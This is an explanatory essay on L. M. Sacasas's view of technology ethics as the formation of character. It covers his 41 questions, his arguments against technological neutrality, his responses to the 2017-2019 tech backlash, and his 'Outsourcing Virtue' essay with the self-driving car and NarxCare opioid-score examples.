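# L. M. Sacasas on technology ethics as the formation of character

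## The first statement: artifacts have ethics, and 41 questions to ask of them

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology and the moral life. He first wrote a blog, The Frailest Thing, and now writes a newsletter, The Convivial Society. The Trinity Forum, a Christian organisation that hosts talks and readings, lists him as executive director of the Christian Study Center in Gainesville, Florida, and as the author of a forthcoming book, *41 Questions: Technology and the Moral Life*. The questions date from a 2014 blog post. In that post and since, he has argued that the first thing to ask about a technology is what sort of people its use makes and what goods it serves. In this shaping, called formation, repeated practice and surroundings gradually alter a person's habits, desires, perception and judgement. Sacasas thinks much institutional ethics of technology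 misses most of the subject because it treats ethics as compliance, which means meeting rules, following procedures or keeping risks within limits.

Sacasas first argued against an older and more popular idea, that technology is neutral. On this view, a tool has no moral character of its own, and only its use can be good or bad. A person can use the same hammer to build a house or break a skull.

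Sacasas draws on several twentieth-century critics of that view. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that artifacts have politics, and one of his examples was the mechanical tomato harvester. As the philosopher John Danaher retells it in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), large farms could afford the machine and small ones could not. The extra tomatoes drove down the price, and the small growers lost income. In a post on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas also borrows Winner's remark that "the real field is already taken", meaning that machines and organisations already order people's lives by the time anyone brings ethics to technology.

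Sacasas takes the idea of technique from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist who used it to mean the drive toward efficient method in every field until efficiency becomes its own end. From Albert Borgmann he takes the device paradigm, in which technology delivers a result with no skill or engagement from the user. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* gives the example of heating, which once required people to learn to build and tend a fire and now requires them only to turn a thermostat. Sacasas writes on The Frailest Thing that a device has users, while a fire had something more like practitioners, and that such a large change in the means also changes the end.

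Ivan Illich, the social critic who wrote *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), judged tools by whether they leave people free to use their own abilities and to depend on one another. He defined conviviality as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence", in a passage reprinted in Mars Hill Audio's *Convivial is beautiful*. The newsletter is named in honour of both that book and Ellul's *The Technological Society*.

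### The reply to Om Malik

In November 2014 Om Malik, founder of the technology news site Gigaom, wrote that people in his industry did not understand the moral side of their work and that it was time to "add an emotional and moral dimension to products". He mostly meant using data ethically and writing clear terms of service. Sacasas answered three days later in *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?*. He found it disconcerting that anyone would present treating customers decently as a discovery. His larger point was that technology already had a moral dimension, so nobody needed to add one, and the only question was whether people recognised it. He later used the same point to criticise a whole industry's ethics programmes.

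The Frailest Thing's *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?* (2014) is dated 29 November 2014, and someone at the research institute Data & Society bookmarked it on 3 December of that year. When Sacasas republished the questions in 2021, in The Convivial Society's *The Questions Concerning Technology*, he mistakenly wrote that he had put them together "back in 2016", but a few paragraphs later he correctly wrote that more than six years had passed.

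Sacasas recalls notes from developers and programmers who had printed the list and put it up where they worked. The 2021 version reached a much larger audience when Ezra Klein interviewed him about it for a *New York Times* podcast, which Daily Maverick's *This week we're listening* (2021) recommended that August.

### How use shapes the user

Sacasas granted that what a person does with a hammer matters, but he also asked how holding it affects the way that person perceives the world and what feelings it arouses. His general claim, in The American Conservative's *Our Great Awakening to the Ethics of Technology*, is that technologies "enter into the circuit of action, habit, virtue, vice, and character". He describes the steps of that circuit across several essays.

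Repeated use of an artifact becomes habit. Someone who takes out a phone in every queue soon does it without deciding to. The habit directs their attention to the screen and away from the queue. It also shapes desire, as they increasingly want something new every few seconds and find an empty minute harder to tolerate. Sacasas's own example is a person who wants to become more patient. In an essay quoted in Thought Shrapnel's *The madman is the man who has lost everything except his reason*, he suspects that "unnoticed patterns of thought, perception, and action" sometimes defeat such wishes. He calls these patterns liturgies, after the fixed forms of worship, and pictures someone handling a smartphone the way others handle rosary beads.

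What people notice and want then affects how they judge and, in time, how they picture a good life. Health-tracking apps clearly illustrate this last step. Belshaw's *Technological Liturgies* reproduces another passage from the same essay, in which Sacasas warns that compulsive users will feel tempted to reduce health and flourishing to whatever the app can measure.

Sacasas offers this as a suspicion about what happens "on occasion", not as an experimental result. Readers can check his examples against their own daily lives, but the examples don't establish how strong the effect is or who is most subject to it.

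He made the idea more usable in The Frailest Thing's *Evaluating the Promise of Technological Outsourcing*, which was prompted by an article by Evan Selinger and Brett Frischmann. They objected to Facebook's plan to have algorithms rate the trustworthiness of content, fearing that users would hand over a kind of judgement that citizens of a democracy need to exercise for themselves. Sacasas turned this worry into a series of questions. He asks what kind of labour the tool displaces (physical, cognitive, emotional, ethical, or the labour of the will) and what that labour was for. He separates a tool's explicit aim, which is what the user sets out to get, from its implicit effects, which are the accompanying changes in the user or in society and are often hard to perceive. He then asks whether the labour was essential or accidental to the aim and to those effects, and which skills it sustained.

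Learning shows why the distinction matters. The quickest method is best if the point is only to obtain information. But if learning is part of becoming a certain kind of person, the method is itself a practice that shapes the learner's character over the years. An apprentice, a reader of long books and someone who learns from the web come away with different habits, even if they all learn the same facts. Charity is a starker case, because a person who pays someone else to do charitable acts may achieve the outcome but has given up part of what could have made the acts virtuous.

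Sacasas calls refusing every such displacement "impossible and undesirable". The difficulty is deciding which activities are "essential". Many people would defend comforting a friend in person as essential, but few would say the same of washing clothes by hand. Where to draw the line depends on some account of a good human life, and his questions rely on one. He concedes this elsewhere on The Frailest Thing, where he describes outsourcing our humanity as letting an app do what we ought to do ourselves, and adds in brackets that the "ought" needs establishing.

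### What the 41 questions examine

The questions are in a loose order, but they can be grouped fairly well by subject. About twenty concern the user's own habits, attention, feelings and desires. The first is "What sort of person will the use of this technology make of me?" Others in this group concern the practices a technology cultivates or displaces, the desires it generates or dissipates, and the user's vision of a good life.

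A smaller group concerns other people, including whether the user comes to see them as means to an end or finds it easier to live as if he had no responsibilities toward his neighbour. Several more are about burdens that the user never sees, such as what other human beings, other creatures and the earth had to supply before he could have the technology. The rest deal with responsibility, and one of them is whether anyone can undo the consequences. The last question on the list is whether the user can be held responsible for what the technology lets him do, with the follow-up "Would I feel better if I couldn't?"

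The 41 questions include harm, risk and consent. Question 33 is about potential harms to the user, to others or to the world, and question 38 is about risks to other people and whether they have consented. Any ethics board would recognise both. Question 37, which has the user imagine everyone using the technology exactly as he does, is close to Kant's test of whether one could will a rule for all. Sacasas includes the concerns of risk assessment among many others, so he should not be read as an opponent of it.

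The first question is the most distinctive. Sacasas cited it on The Frailest Thing when discussing a clip from the robotics company Boston Dynamics, in which someone kicks a dog-like robot and it keeps its balance. One AI researcher held that the kick could be unethical only if the robot felt pain. Sacasas thought this left out the person doing the kicking. He also asked the reverse question, what sort of person my use of this technology reveals me to be.

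The list offers no way to combine the answers into a decision. The questions have no weights or order of priority, so two honest people could work through all 41 and reach opposite decisions about the same product. Sacasas called the list a start in 2014, and in 2021 he disclaimed any "unique profundity" for it.

### Satellite navigation, examined twice

Satellite navigation is a fair test because nearly everyone has used it and hardly anyone thinks it is immoral. Sacasas uses it as an example in the outsourcing essay. Its explicit aim is to get people from A to B, and an implicit effect may be to change how they experience place.

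A reviewer could check a navigation app against a short list of risks. Are the maps accurate? Does the screen distract the driver? Who can see the location data, and did the driver agree to that? What happens if the signal drops? The answers might reveal real problems, but each has a remedy. Fresher maps can keep drivers off closed roads, spoken directions can let them watch the traffic, proper consent settings can keep their location history out of the wrong hands, and maps stored on the phone can keep them from being stranded without a signal. The review ends once these remedies are in place.

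In *Beyond the Trolley Car*, an essay on self-driving cars in The Frailest Thing, Sacasas proposes replacing the question "What could go wrong?" with "What if it all goes right?" He argues that people come to trust technologies that work well and stop noticing them, and that such technologies shape habits and judgement at least as much as the ones that cause accidents.

Question 8, on displaced practices, then applies to reading a map, planning a route the night before and asking a stranger the way. Question 10 is about what the user ignores, which for a driver might be landmarks and street names. Question 4 is about the experience of place, and someone who has lived in a town for a year may realise that she knows it only as a series of turns. Question 36 is whether she thinks more or less. She probably thinks less about the route, though perhaps more about the traffic or the passenger beside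 her. If everyone follows the same guidance (question 37), a quiet residential street may fill with cars, burdening people who never opened the app. But question 24, on new possibilities for action and whether they are good, may reveal a benefit, since a person with a poor sense of direction may now travel alone to places she would once have avoided.

All of these are possibilities, and some of them need to be measured. New York Times Opinion's *41 Questions For The Technologies We Use, and That Use Us*, the description of the Klein episode, states as common knowledge that Google Maps is wiping out our sense of direction and that it keeps us from being lost. The first claim has to be tested by experiment, because a list of questions can't settle it.

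A risk manager could fairly object that a longer checklist, with lines for "loss of skill" and "effects on non-users", would catch much of this and bring the two methods closer. But someone would still have to decide whether finding one's own way is a skill worth keeping. A hiker and a courier might give different answers, and both would have to talk about what the skill is good for. Sacasas wants people to have that conversation, and a reviewer can complete the checklist without it.

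### How much of neutrality survives

A good defender of neutrality can accept nearly everything in the last few paragraphs. They can say that people still design the app, choose to open it and decide whether to look out of the window, and that people's values explain what they do. Danaher acknowledges in the IEET essay that this view is attractive because, for most of history, humans have conceived, made and used every tool, so there was always someone to praise or blame.

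Sacasas takes a precise version from the philosopher David Morrow. In this version, an invention can have bad consequences only if people have vicious (morally condemnable) preferences about its use, or if minimally decent people act out of ignorance. It can have good consequences only if people have decent preferences, or if vicious people act out of ignorance.

Morrow thinks this thesis is false. He argues that technology makes some actions easier, and so changes what people do without changing what they want. He imagines a woman who lives three hours from New York and goes to her community theatre because a trip to Broadway takes nine hours. A fast train cuts that to five, and she may well switch. Her preferences aren't vicious before or after the change. The same reasoning applies to fishing. Industrial equipment makes it easier for each boat to take more, and crews acting on ordinary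 motives can together wipe out the stock. The consequence is bad, but Morrow sees no vicious preference behind it.

The defender can reply that a fisherman who knows the stock is collapsing and still overfishes is hardly innocent. Danaher has some sympathy with this. He argues that knowledge affects blame, and that the line between decent and condemnable choices is harder to draw than Morrow allows. He adds that technology can also be biased toward the good, as when cheaper monitoring helps people enforce an agreement.

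Morrow holds preferences fixed and changes the costs, whereas Sacasas thinks that using a technology changes the preferences themselves. If he is right, the defender's explanation is correct for any single choice but incomplete over ten years. A man's decision to stream a series tonight expresses his values, but a decade of streaming helped form those values. This is why Sacasas, in The American Conservative, calls the neutral view "not so much wrong as it is inadequate". Borgmann similarly found the view of technology as a mere tool "unassailable" in any particular case but "short-sighted" about the whole, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same exchange continues over the internet and AI, which the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis has compared to the printing press and the automobile, as tools for good ends and bad. A reviewer in Christianity Today granted that this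 was true "in a bare sense" but objected that the tool also molds its users.

The defender could also reply that people chose their earlier uses too, and that two people with the same phone can turn out very differently. Sacasas can accept both points, since he writes of "predispositions" and a "bent", which leave room for choice. He also denies that tools have a will of their own. When the scholar Ned O'Gorman argued that a trigger "wants to be pulled", Sacasas recalled holding a baseball indoors and feeling a strong urge to throw it, but he concluded on The Frailest Thing that "the wanting is always mine", even when an object prompts it. He worried that "what the algorithm wanted" would become the new "I was just following orders".

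On responsibility, Sacasas is closer to the defenders of neutrality than his titles suggest. They still disagree about how much to examine before someone takes up a tool. He has the better case here, provided that using a tool does shape the user's character, and by more than a tiny amount. A defender of neutrality who counted slow changes in the user among the consequences of use would have little left to argue with him about.

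Sacasas thought that many people who rejected neutrality were overlooking those slow changes as well. In The Frailest Thing's *Technology Is Not Neutral* (2018), he observed that journalists now readily said technology was not neutral, and that they usually meant platforms built to hook their users or algorithms that repeat their programmers' prejudices. He pointed out that these cases could even count as examples of neutrality, in which the designer rather than the user turns a tool to bad ends. Sacasas held that even "benevolently designed technologies are not neutral", so he did not expect better design to remove the moral problem, as people who reason this way would.

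## The technology backlash, 2017 to 2019: why ethics cannot simply be added

After the 2016 US presidential election, Americans learned that Russian agents had used Facebook's advertising tools to target voters with false stories. They later learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the data of more than 87 million Facebook users under false pretences. In April 2018 Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Former executives and designers admitted that their platforms had been built to be addictive, and Tristan Harris, once a "design ethicist" at Google, became the best-known figure in a new Center for Humane Technology. Sacasas tells much of this story in *The Tech Backlash We Really Need* (2018), an essay for The New Atlantis.

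In The American Conservative, Sacasas called the new interest in ethics "a welcome development", but he was irritated that the newcomers seemed not to know that critics had been giving the same warnings for a century. When the data scientist Cathy O'Neil accused academics in November 2017 of being asleep at the wheel, many scholars answered that they were awake but not at the wheel. Sacasas's main reservation was the one he had put to Om Malik in 2014, that reformers still thought of ethics as something a company could add.

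### Five objections to adding ethics

Kumail Nanjiani, an actor in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, visited technology companies to research his role. He wrote on Twitter that employees were shocked when he raised ethical concerns, and he concluded that nobody was asking such questions. Users retweeted the thread more than 17,000 times. Sacasas responded with five points in *One Does Not Simply Add Ethics to Technology*, published in The Frailest Thing.

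Sacasas argued that both society and the technology industry have a stake in the idea that technology is neutral. People have placed immense hope in technology, and that hope makes sense only if technology is neutral or reliably good. Anyone who wants an algorithm to settle what is true, for example, has to believe that it is free of the biases of human reasoning. The industry's stake is plainer, because makers of neutral tools can't be held responsible for the consequences, and customers buy more readily when a purchase raises no moral question.

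Next he asked whose ethics would be added. People in a diverse society hold rival views of how to live, so a designer who agrees that technology is morally loaded still doesn't know which view to follow. Sacasas thinks neutrality appeals to people partly because it seems to spare them the mess of living with that disagreement.

He also argued that contemporary technology already has its own ethic, with axioms such as "faster is always better" and "efficiency is always good". Here he condenses Ellul's technique and Borgmann's device paradigm. At a delivery company, for example, someone who proposes slowing the service so that couriers can rest will have to justify the delay, while a colleague who cuts a minute from each trip will not have to explain why that is good.

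His last point was that ethics depends on communities, whose stories and practices give moral words their force. He took it from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre by way of Langdon Winner, as he explains in The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Moral Discourse, and Political Communities*. MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* that modern moral disputes never end because each side reasons well from premises from a different tradition, and the sides share no standard for choosing between those premises. Winner's example is automation. One side holds that computerising offices and factories does the greatest good for the greatest number because it lowers costs, even though it eliminates jobs. The other holds that an economy rests on skills handed down between generations, so automation that destroys them harms workers and society. Winner added that modern politics has no institutions where defining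 the common good in technology policy is considered a legitimate task.

The remarks about society's hopes and the industry's interests diagnose why people believe in neutrality, but they are not arguments about whether the belief is true. A drug company has a stake in its drug being safe, and the drug may still be safe. The claim about a built-in ethic is also a diagnosis, and "always" overstates it, since regulators make drug companies spend years on trials. It would be easier to defend the claim that there is a default preference for speed.

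"Whose ethics?" is a real objection, and anyone who wants to add ethics to a product should answer it. The argument from communities claims more and is more open to doubt. Both sides Winner describes appeal to the good of society, and employers and unions do settle disputes about automation, though usually by bargaining, which can leave both parties with the views they started with. This is consistent with MacIntyre's point about agreement, but that point doesn't show that people who disagree can't act together.

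Sacasas ended by admitting, "I have no obvious solutions." At best, he hoped designers would bring the ethical consequences of their tools into view instead of hiding them. He gave no example of such a design. A designer who tried would have to decide which consequences to show, which again raises the question of whose ethics to use.

### Technology that works as intended

Sacasas takes from the French theorist Paul Virilio the idea that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. Many critics in the backlash treated Facebook's troubles as shipwrecks, caused by accident, carelessness or bad actors. In the New Atlantis essay, Sacasas calls that view incomplete and raises the same question he asks about self-driving cars: "What if it all goes right?" He has readers imagine that the problems of privacy, data collection and political advertising had been solved to the critics' satisfaction.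 People would still need to ask what kind of discourse social media encourages as a default public square, and what idea of political action its habitual users acquire.

The congressional hearing illustrates his point. The few pointed questions were about Facebook's duty to protect user data. As Sacasas saw it, nobody seemed worried about whether campaigns should run on voter data at all. Even with clear terms of service, informed consent and secure storage, a candidate could send every voter a different message, and voters would have no common speech to argue over. The Russian advertisements also support his view, because the agents who bought them used Facebook's targeting tools for roughly their intended purpose.

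Sacasas writes that regulation should be pursued where it can secure more just outcomes, but he doubts that it can reach the deeper effects or that people will leave voluntarily. During the #DeleteFacebook campaign, nine percent of 1,000 Americans in one survey claimed to have deleted their accounts, yet analytics reports suggested that Facebook had more US users that April than a year before. Sacasas explains this with what the historian Lewis Mumford in 1964 called a "magnificent bribe". Modern technology offers food, housing, medical care and entertainment in abundance, provided that people accept what the system supplies and ask for nothing else.

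The argument is logically sound, since fixing one fault leaves the others in place. But the essay does not answer the questions it raises about discourse and political habits, so a reader can accept the argument and still not know how large the remaining problem is.

### An unstated account of the human being

The Frailest Thing's *DNA Kits, Alchemy, and the Essence of Technology* describes a venture that asks prospective roommates for a saliva sample and a personality test, then tells them what sort of person to live with. Sacasas calls the example trivial in itself, but he uses it to ask what assumptions about human nature the use of a technology depends on or encourages. Someone who relies on the kit assumes that a laboratory can detect compatibility from saliva, while roommates who argue about the dishes and agree on a rota assume that people can work out how to live together.

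In *Why We Can't Have Humane Technology*, a post from early 2018, Sacasas argues more generally that technology conveys "an anthropology", an understanding of what a human being is. People absorb this understanding through formation, without anyone having to state it. He argues that modern technology rests on the assumption that human nature is infinitely malleable, so people can always be made to fit the next system.

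Sacasas wrote on The Frailest Thing that he was "less than enthusiastic" about the Center for Humane Technology. The center proposed to align technology with humanity, but he saw no public agreement on what humanity is or what it needs. Worse, he thought the technology had already influenced the ideas reformers would use to judge it. He added that reform isn't useless just because it fails to address the whole problem.

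One objection to the claim about malleability comes from the center's own account of addictive design. Designers who set out to hijack attention rely on weaknesses that hardly vary from one user to the next, which suggests that they see human nature as rather fixed. Sacasas could reply that they exploit the fixed part in order to change the rest. That is plausible, but if part of human nature is fixed, its malleability is not "infinite."

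### "There is no we there"

Sacasas also wrote about the lack of agreement in *The Rhetorical We and the Ethics of Technology* (2017), a short post on The Frailest Thing that he later retitled *There Is No "We"*. He was answering *Questioning AI ethics doesn't make you a gloomy Luddite*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM that urged readers to remember what makes "us" human and to decide what type of society "we" would like. Sacasas objected that the pronoun referred to nobody. He argued that individuals are often powerless, the state is in many respects beholden to technology, and very few communities between the two could deliberate about technology and then direct its use.

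Sacasas acknowledges that he is reading the article against its intended meaning. He quotes only its closing paragraphs, which make it seem vaguer than it was. Earlier paragraphs name some of those guiding AI, including the Partnership on AI, whose founders included Amazon, Google and Facebook, and criticize legislators for falling behind. The names still support his case, because the article invites the public to decide, and a consortium of technology companies is not the public.

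A reader commented under the post that "we" does have a meaning, since everyone on the planet is caught in the same dilemma. That is true of people who are affected together, but Sacasas was asking who can decide together, and sharing a dilemma doesn't by itself give people a way to do that. The American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics has since taken a position between the two. In *Offloading Ourselves*, published in The New Atlantis, the council starts by asking who "we" are and hope to become. It grants that this "we" takes many forms in a pluralistic society, but holds that a shared human nature gives rise to shared concerns. If so, people can begin a conversation before they form a community, though the conversation still can't bind anyone.

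### Why formation is not self-help

The 41 questions are mostly in the first person singular, so a reader could easily take them for a self-improvement exercise in which users examine their habits and adjust their settings. One commenter on the five-point essay defended roughly that approach. He had turned off his Facebook notifications, filed his news into folders and gone back to writing letters by hand, and he preferred this autonomy to ethical guidelines from above. Another reader asked how redirecting a newsfeed would address the strip mines that supply the minerals for Facebook's servers.

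Sacasas is closer to the second reader. In The American Conservative he writes that on these matters "the individual is not an effective locus of resistance". He uses a scheme from *The Techno-Human Condition*, by Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, which sorts technology into three levels:

- Level I is a tool that serves a clear purpose. An airliner gets a passenger from New York to Seattle, and does it very well.
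- Level II is the system around the tool. The air transport system is often frustrating and inefficient, even though each plane is safe and reliable.
- Level III is the effect on the whole Earth, including all the cultural developments connected with flight. Nobody can fully understand or predict it.

People nearly always think at Level I, where personal choice seems to be enough. A mother who gives up a messaging app has made a Level I decision, and she encounters Level II when her son's school sends all its notices through that app. Sacasas still thinks personal choices matter, but he argues that people may be able to keep their commitments only alongside others who share them. If the other parents had also given up the app, the school would probably have found another way to reach them.

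Sacasas returned to the gap between individual and state in The Frailest Thing's *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities* (2019). Winner had warned in 1992 that companies would bring in philosophers late in the design process as "values experts", to add an ethics result to the other test results, and that these philosophers would have no community to advise. Sacasas thought little had changed. Personal choices can't govern technologies that operate across whole societies, and laws need public consensus and can't address every effect on a person's life. He wanted different strategies for different scales, though he said again that he had no solution. He hoped that existing moral communities would help their members think about how technology shapes them, and his model was the Amish, who decide together which technologies to accept.

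Within a week, Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog that opposes government control of technology, published a reply. *An Esoteric Reading of LM Sacasas* (2019) pointed out that Sacasas followed Winner in doubting the rhetorical "we", but then wrote that "we" had taken neutrality for granted. It argued that if no such community exists, there is no gap in governance for that community to fill. This doesn't follow, because a town can lack a fire brigade whether or not its residents think of themselves as a community.

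The blog's other objection, that people already organize and act in the space between individual and state, is better. A campaign by mothers got Facebook to change its policy on breastfeeding photographs, groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation sue platforms and local governments, and journalists have forced changes at Google and Apple. Sacasas therefore overstated how empty that space is. But a group can win a change of policy without its members ever discussing what daily use of the platform does to them, which is the discussion he wanted communities to have.

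### Ethics beside law and political economy

Critics on the left had a different complaint, that ethics without legal or economic action is ineffective and at worst serves as a company's public relations. In *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, a Guardian article from May 2018 that Pocket reposted, Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel described a "tech humanism" that offers better design as its main remedy. They argued that the real problem is power, because a few billionaires own the infrastructure of everyone else's lives. They said talk of humane design ignores this and may help the industry escape serious reform.

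Critics still make this complaint. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, notes that nobody can force anyone to be ethical, which limits the harms that ethics can prevent. He also says there is no ethics of hammers, a claim Sacasas has disputed since 2014. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2026) goes further, arguing that AI cannot be ethical until the economic structure that produces it changes.

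Sacasas's *In Defense of Technology Ethics, Properly Understood*, published on The Frailest Thing, replied to the general objection. He accepted that companies can use ethics as a shield, but said the answer is "to move on all fronts". Laws rest on some view of what is right, so legislators who set ethics aside will work from an unexamined view. Law also shouldn't cover all of moral life, and people need to think about the norms outside it. He suggested that the formative effects of technology may already have weakened society's ability to pass good laws. He also asked what individuals should do about the disorder in their own lives while they wait for legislation.

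Sacasas made a related case against Tarnoff and Weigel in *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, on his blog The Frailest Thing. He said they were "almost certainly right" that the industry could absorb the humanist critique and grow stronger. But they wanted public or worker ownership, and he asked what the new owners would do. A user-owned Facebook might still damage political life, and its users might be content to trade their data for convenience. Anyone who decides that they shouldn't needs a view of what is good for people. Tarnoff and Weigel had objected that human nature changes with our tools and so can't serve as a standard. Sacasas answered that their evidence, an article on how the human hand may have evolved with stone tools, concerned changes over many millennia and was no help in judging a phone.

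The reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses ethical reflection altogether. Even the Triple Ampersand essay, which puts politics first, says that politics is always ethical. The reply is weaker against a critic who worries about priorities. Legislators have limited time, and a company that announces an ethics board may persuade them to spend it elsewhere, so that progress on ethics delays legislation. Sacasas says that people should resist this capture of ethics but doesn't say how. When a reader asked what a civil-society institution for the ethics of technology would look like concretely, he called it "the million dollar question" and answered briefly that institutions should examine how technological change affects their own aims.

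*Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* (Mühlhoff, 2025) shows one way to combine the two positions. Mühlhoff wants ethics to stop treating the individual as the centre of moral deliberation and to cultivate the virtues of character that enable people to question structures of power. Sacasas's concern with formation can accommodate this, and it would give his communities something definite to practise, although a person formed only to question power would lack much of what Sacasas means by a good life.

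### The benefits of innovation, and a critique that changed little

Defenders of innovation thought that critics of technology were blind to its benefits. The Daily Economy's *The Radicalization of Modern Tech Criticism*, by a writer at the Mercatus Center, cites decades of research linking innovation to economic growth and human well-being, and accuses critics of wanting to freeze progress. The article names Evgeny Morozov, Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, among others. It does not name Sacasas, who has never called for the "degrowth movement" it attributes to Morozov. But he recommended Frischmann and Selinger's book *Re-Engineering Humanity* as a model for combining ethics with law, so part of the criticism applies to him.

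He had already met a version of it from the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who had faulted the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, for failing to imagine how well their descendants would live. Sacasas answered on The Frailest Thing that a family facing destitution gets no comfort from a future moon landing, and that people who tell the story of progress tend to leave out those it harmed. This is a good reply about who gets hurt, but it doesn't weigh the benefits. When he adopts Mumford's "bribe", he includes medical care among the inducements, and a parent whose child was saved by antibiotics would find that an odd way to describe them. An ethics concerned with human flourishing has to count such benefits as part of it.

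The two sides are closer on the Amish than one might expect. The Daily Economy article says we can learn much from their way of life because it is voluntary, and it objects only to critics who would impose limits on everyone else. That objection mostly does not apply to Sacasas's hope for communities that guide their own members.

Alan Jacobs, who shares many of Sacasas's sources, makes a criticism that is harder to answer. In his New Atlantis essay *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, he gathers the arguments of Illich, Borgmann, the physicist Ursula Franklin and others into what he calls the Standard Critique of Technology. He thinks the critique is correct but has done nothing to slow the technologies it describes. One reason is that the critics presented it mainly in books, which few people read. Another is that most people choose whatever saves mental effort without setting them apart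 from their peers, and the critics have no answer to that. Jacobs turns to Daoism for help, particularly to a passage in the *Tao Te Ching* about a village whose people own powerful tools but leave them unused because they are content without them.

Sacasas had conceded the failure himself, writing in 2018 that earlier calls for humane technology had "not amounted to much". Jacobs's point doesn't refute him, since a critique can be true and have no effect. But it is more awkward for Sacasas than for most critics, because he holds that ethics exists in shared practices and can't simply be applied from outside. By that standard, an essay that persuades its readers without changing their habits has not yet achieved what he thinks ethics is for. The Amish and the Daoist villagers both judge their tools by a way of life they already have, while most of his readers would first have to build such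 a way of life.

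## Rules in place of judgement, 2021 to 2023: the argument of "Outsourcing Virtue"

People who can't agree on a way of life can often agree on a set of rules. Sacasas considered the drawbacks of that arrangement in *Outsourcing Virtue*, an essay he sent to subscribers of The Convivial Society in 2021 and expanded for a 2023 symposium in the magazine The Point. He uses the title phrase to mean relying on systems so that people don't need to exercise good judgement or character. He begins with T. S. Eliot, who wrote in a play of the mid-1930s about people "dreaming of systems so perfect that no one will need to be good".

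### How the cycle works

Sacasas moves between bureaucracy, medicine and social media, but his argument comes down to five steps:

1. Some systems promise that nobody will need to be good. A clerk in a large bureaucracy doesn't need wisdom if the rulebook covers the case in front of him. A technological fix makes a similar promise when it seems to spare a society the mutual care and responsible government that a problem would otherwise require.
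2. Other systems are so imperfect that everyone must be extraordinarily good. Someone who wants to check a disputed claim online needs the patience to keep looking and the courage to disagree with friends, and needs them every day.
3. Most people fall short, and their failures create demand for more rules. When users spread lies and abuse on a platform, lawmakers press the company to moderate posts more strictly.
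4. Scale drives the cycle. Neighbours can settle a quarrel by talking, but nobody can do that for millions of strangers posting at once, so companies turn to codes and automated decisions.
5. Institutions come to judge human activity as risk management. Unpredictable people then look like faults in the system, although Sacasas thinks unpredictable situations are where people exercise judgement and acquire virtue.

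The claim about imperfect systems is the most original of these. Sacasas came close to it in November 2020, when he wrote in The Convivial Society that managing online information demands "continuous and conscious attention triage". In The Point he recalls that the technology critic Evgeny Morozov bought a safe with a timer to lock away his phone, then found he could unscrew the timer and locked up the screwdriver too. Sacasas thinks digital media surround people with temptations that can take a monk's self-discipline to manage. He borrows Pascal's complaint about the Stoics, who concluded "that we can always do what we can sometimes do".

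The third step is weaker, because people sometimes want rules for reasons other than a lack of virtue. A conscientious junior doctor may still misread a dose in her twentieth hour on duty, so she needs a limit on her hours more than a better character.

The cycle would also be more vicious if rules left people less able to judge for themselves. Sacasas hardly argues for this in "Outsourcing Virtue", but he argued for it in his earlier essay on self-driving cars.

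### Responsibility in a self-driving car

Sacasas wrote *Beyond the Trolley Car* on The Frailest Thing no earlier than spring 2018. He was responding to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona and to an Atlantic article by Ian Bogost that The Lowdown Blog (2018) reposted that April.

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on self-driving cars use the problem to ask what the software should do when every option kills someone. Bogost thought it too blunt for that purpose. He also pointed out that Philippa Foot, who devised it, belonged to the virtue ethics tradition, which mainly concerns a person's character. Sacasas agreed, and added that the problem favours theories made of rules or calculations, the kind engineers can hope to program.

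Sacasas also thought it misleading because a driver in such an emergency has no time to reason and simply reacts. He argued that when a car makes the calculation, people hand over moral responsibility rather than reasoning. A driver who swerves and kills a cyclist has to live with it, and may face the cyclist's family and ask their forgiveness, none of which a car can do. Sacasas feared that people surrounded by such machines would gradually lose the capacity to feel the burden of responsibility.

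This would explain how rules and automation create a need for more of both, but it is a prediction, and Sacasas offers no evidence of the loss. He also goes too far when he says distributed responsibility is another name for evaded responsibility. If a surgical team leaves a sponge inside a patient, the surgeon, the nurse who miscounted and the hospital can each answer for a share. Sacasas does allow that new legal and moral categories might help. He doesn't say how many extra deaths would be worth accepting to keep drivers responsible if self-driving cars turned out to be safer.

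### NarxCare: an advisory score that doctors fear to ignore

The main example in "Outsourcing Virtue" is NarxCare, software that uses state databases of controlled drug prescriptions to score American patients on their risk of misusing opioids or overdosing on them. Sacasas took the case from a 2021 Wired article by Maia Szalavitz. In his summary, a 32-year-old woman with endometriosis lost her pain medication because of a high score, with no explanation and no way to contest it.

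Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, retells the same article in more detail. A hospital gave the woman, Kathryn, opioids for severe pain, then discharged her a couple of days later without giving a reason, while she was still unwell. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her because of the score, which Kathryn hadn't known about. Sacasas's summary agrees, but Pozzi makes it clearer that people made these decisions, even though nobody explained them to the patient.

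The maker, Appriss, now called Bamboo Health, states that its scores are "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making", so doctors are officially free to disagree with them. But according to the Wired passage Sacasas quotes, most states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the monitoring system before they supply controlled drugs, and those who don't can lose their licences. The law requires them to look at the system, and fear leads them to follow its scores. Pozzi adds that a doctor who prescribes to a flagged patient risks a reputation as an overprescriber, which can also end in the loss of a licence. She will have to explain her decision if that patient overdoses, but she may never have to explain a refusal that leaves the patient in pain for a month.

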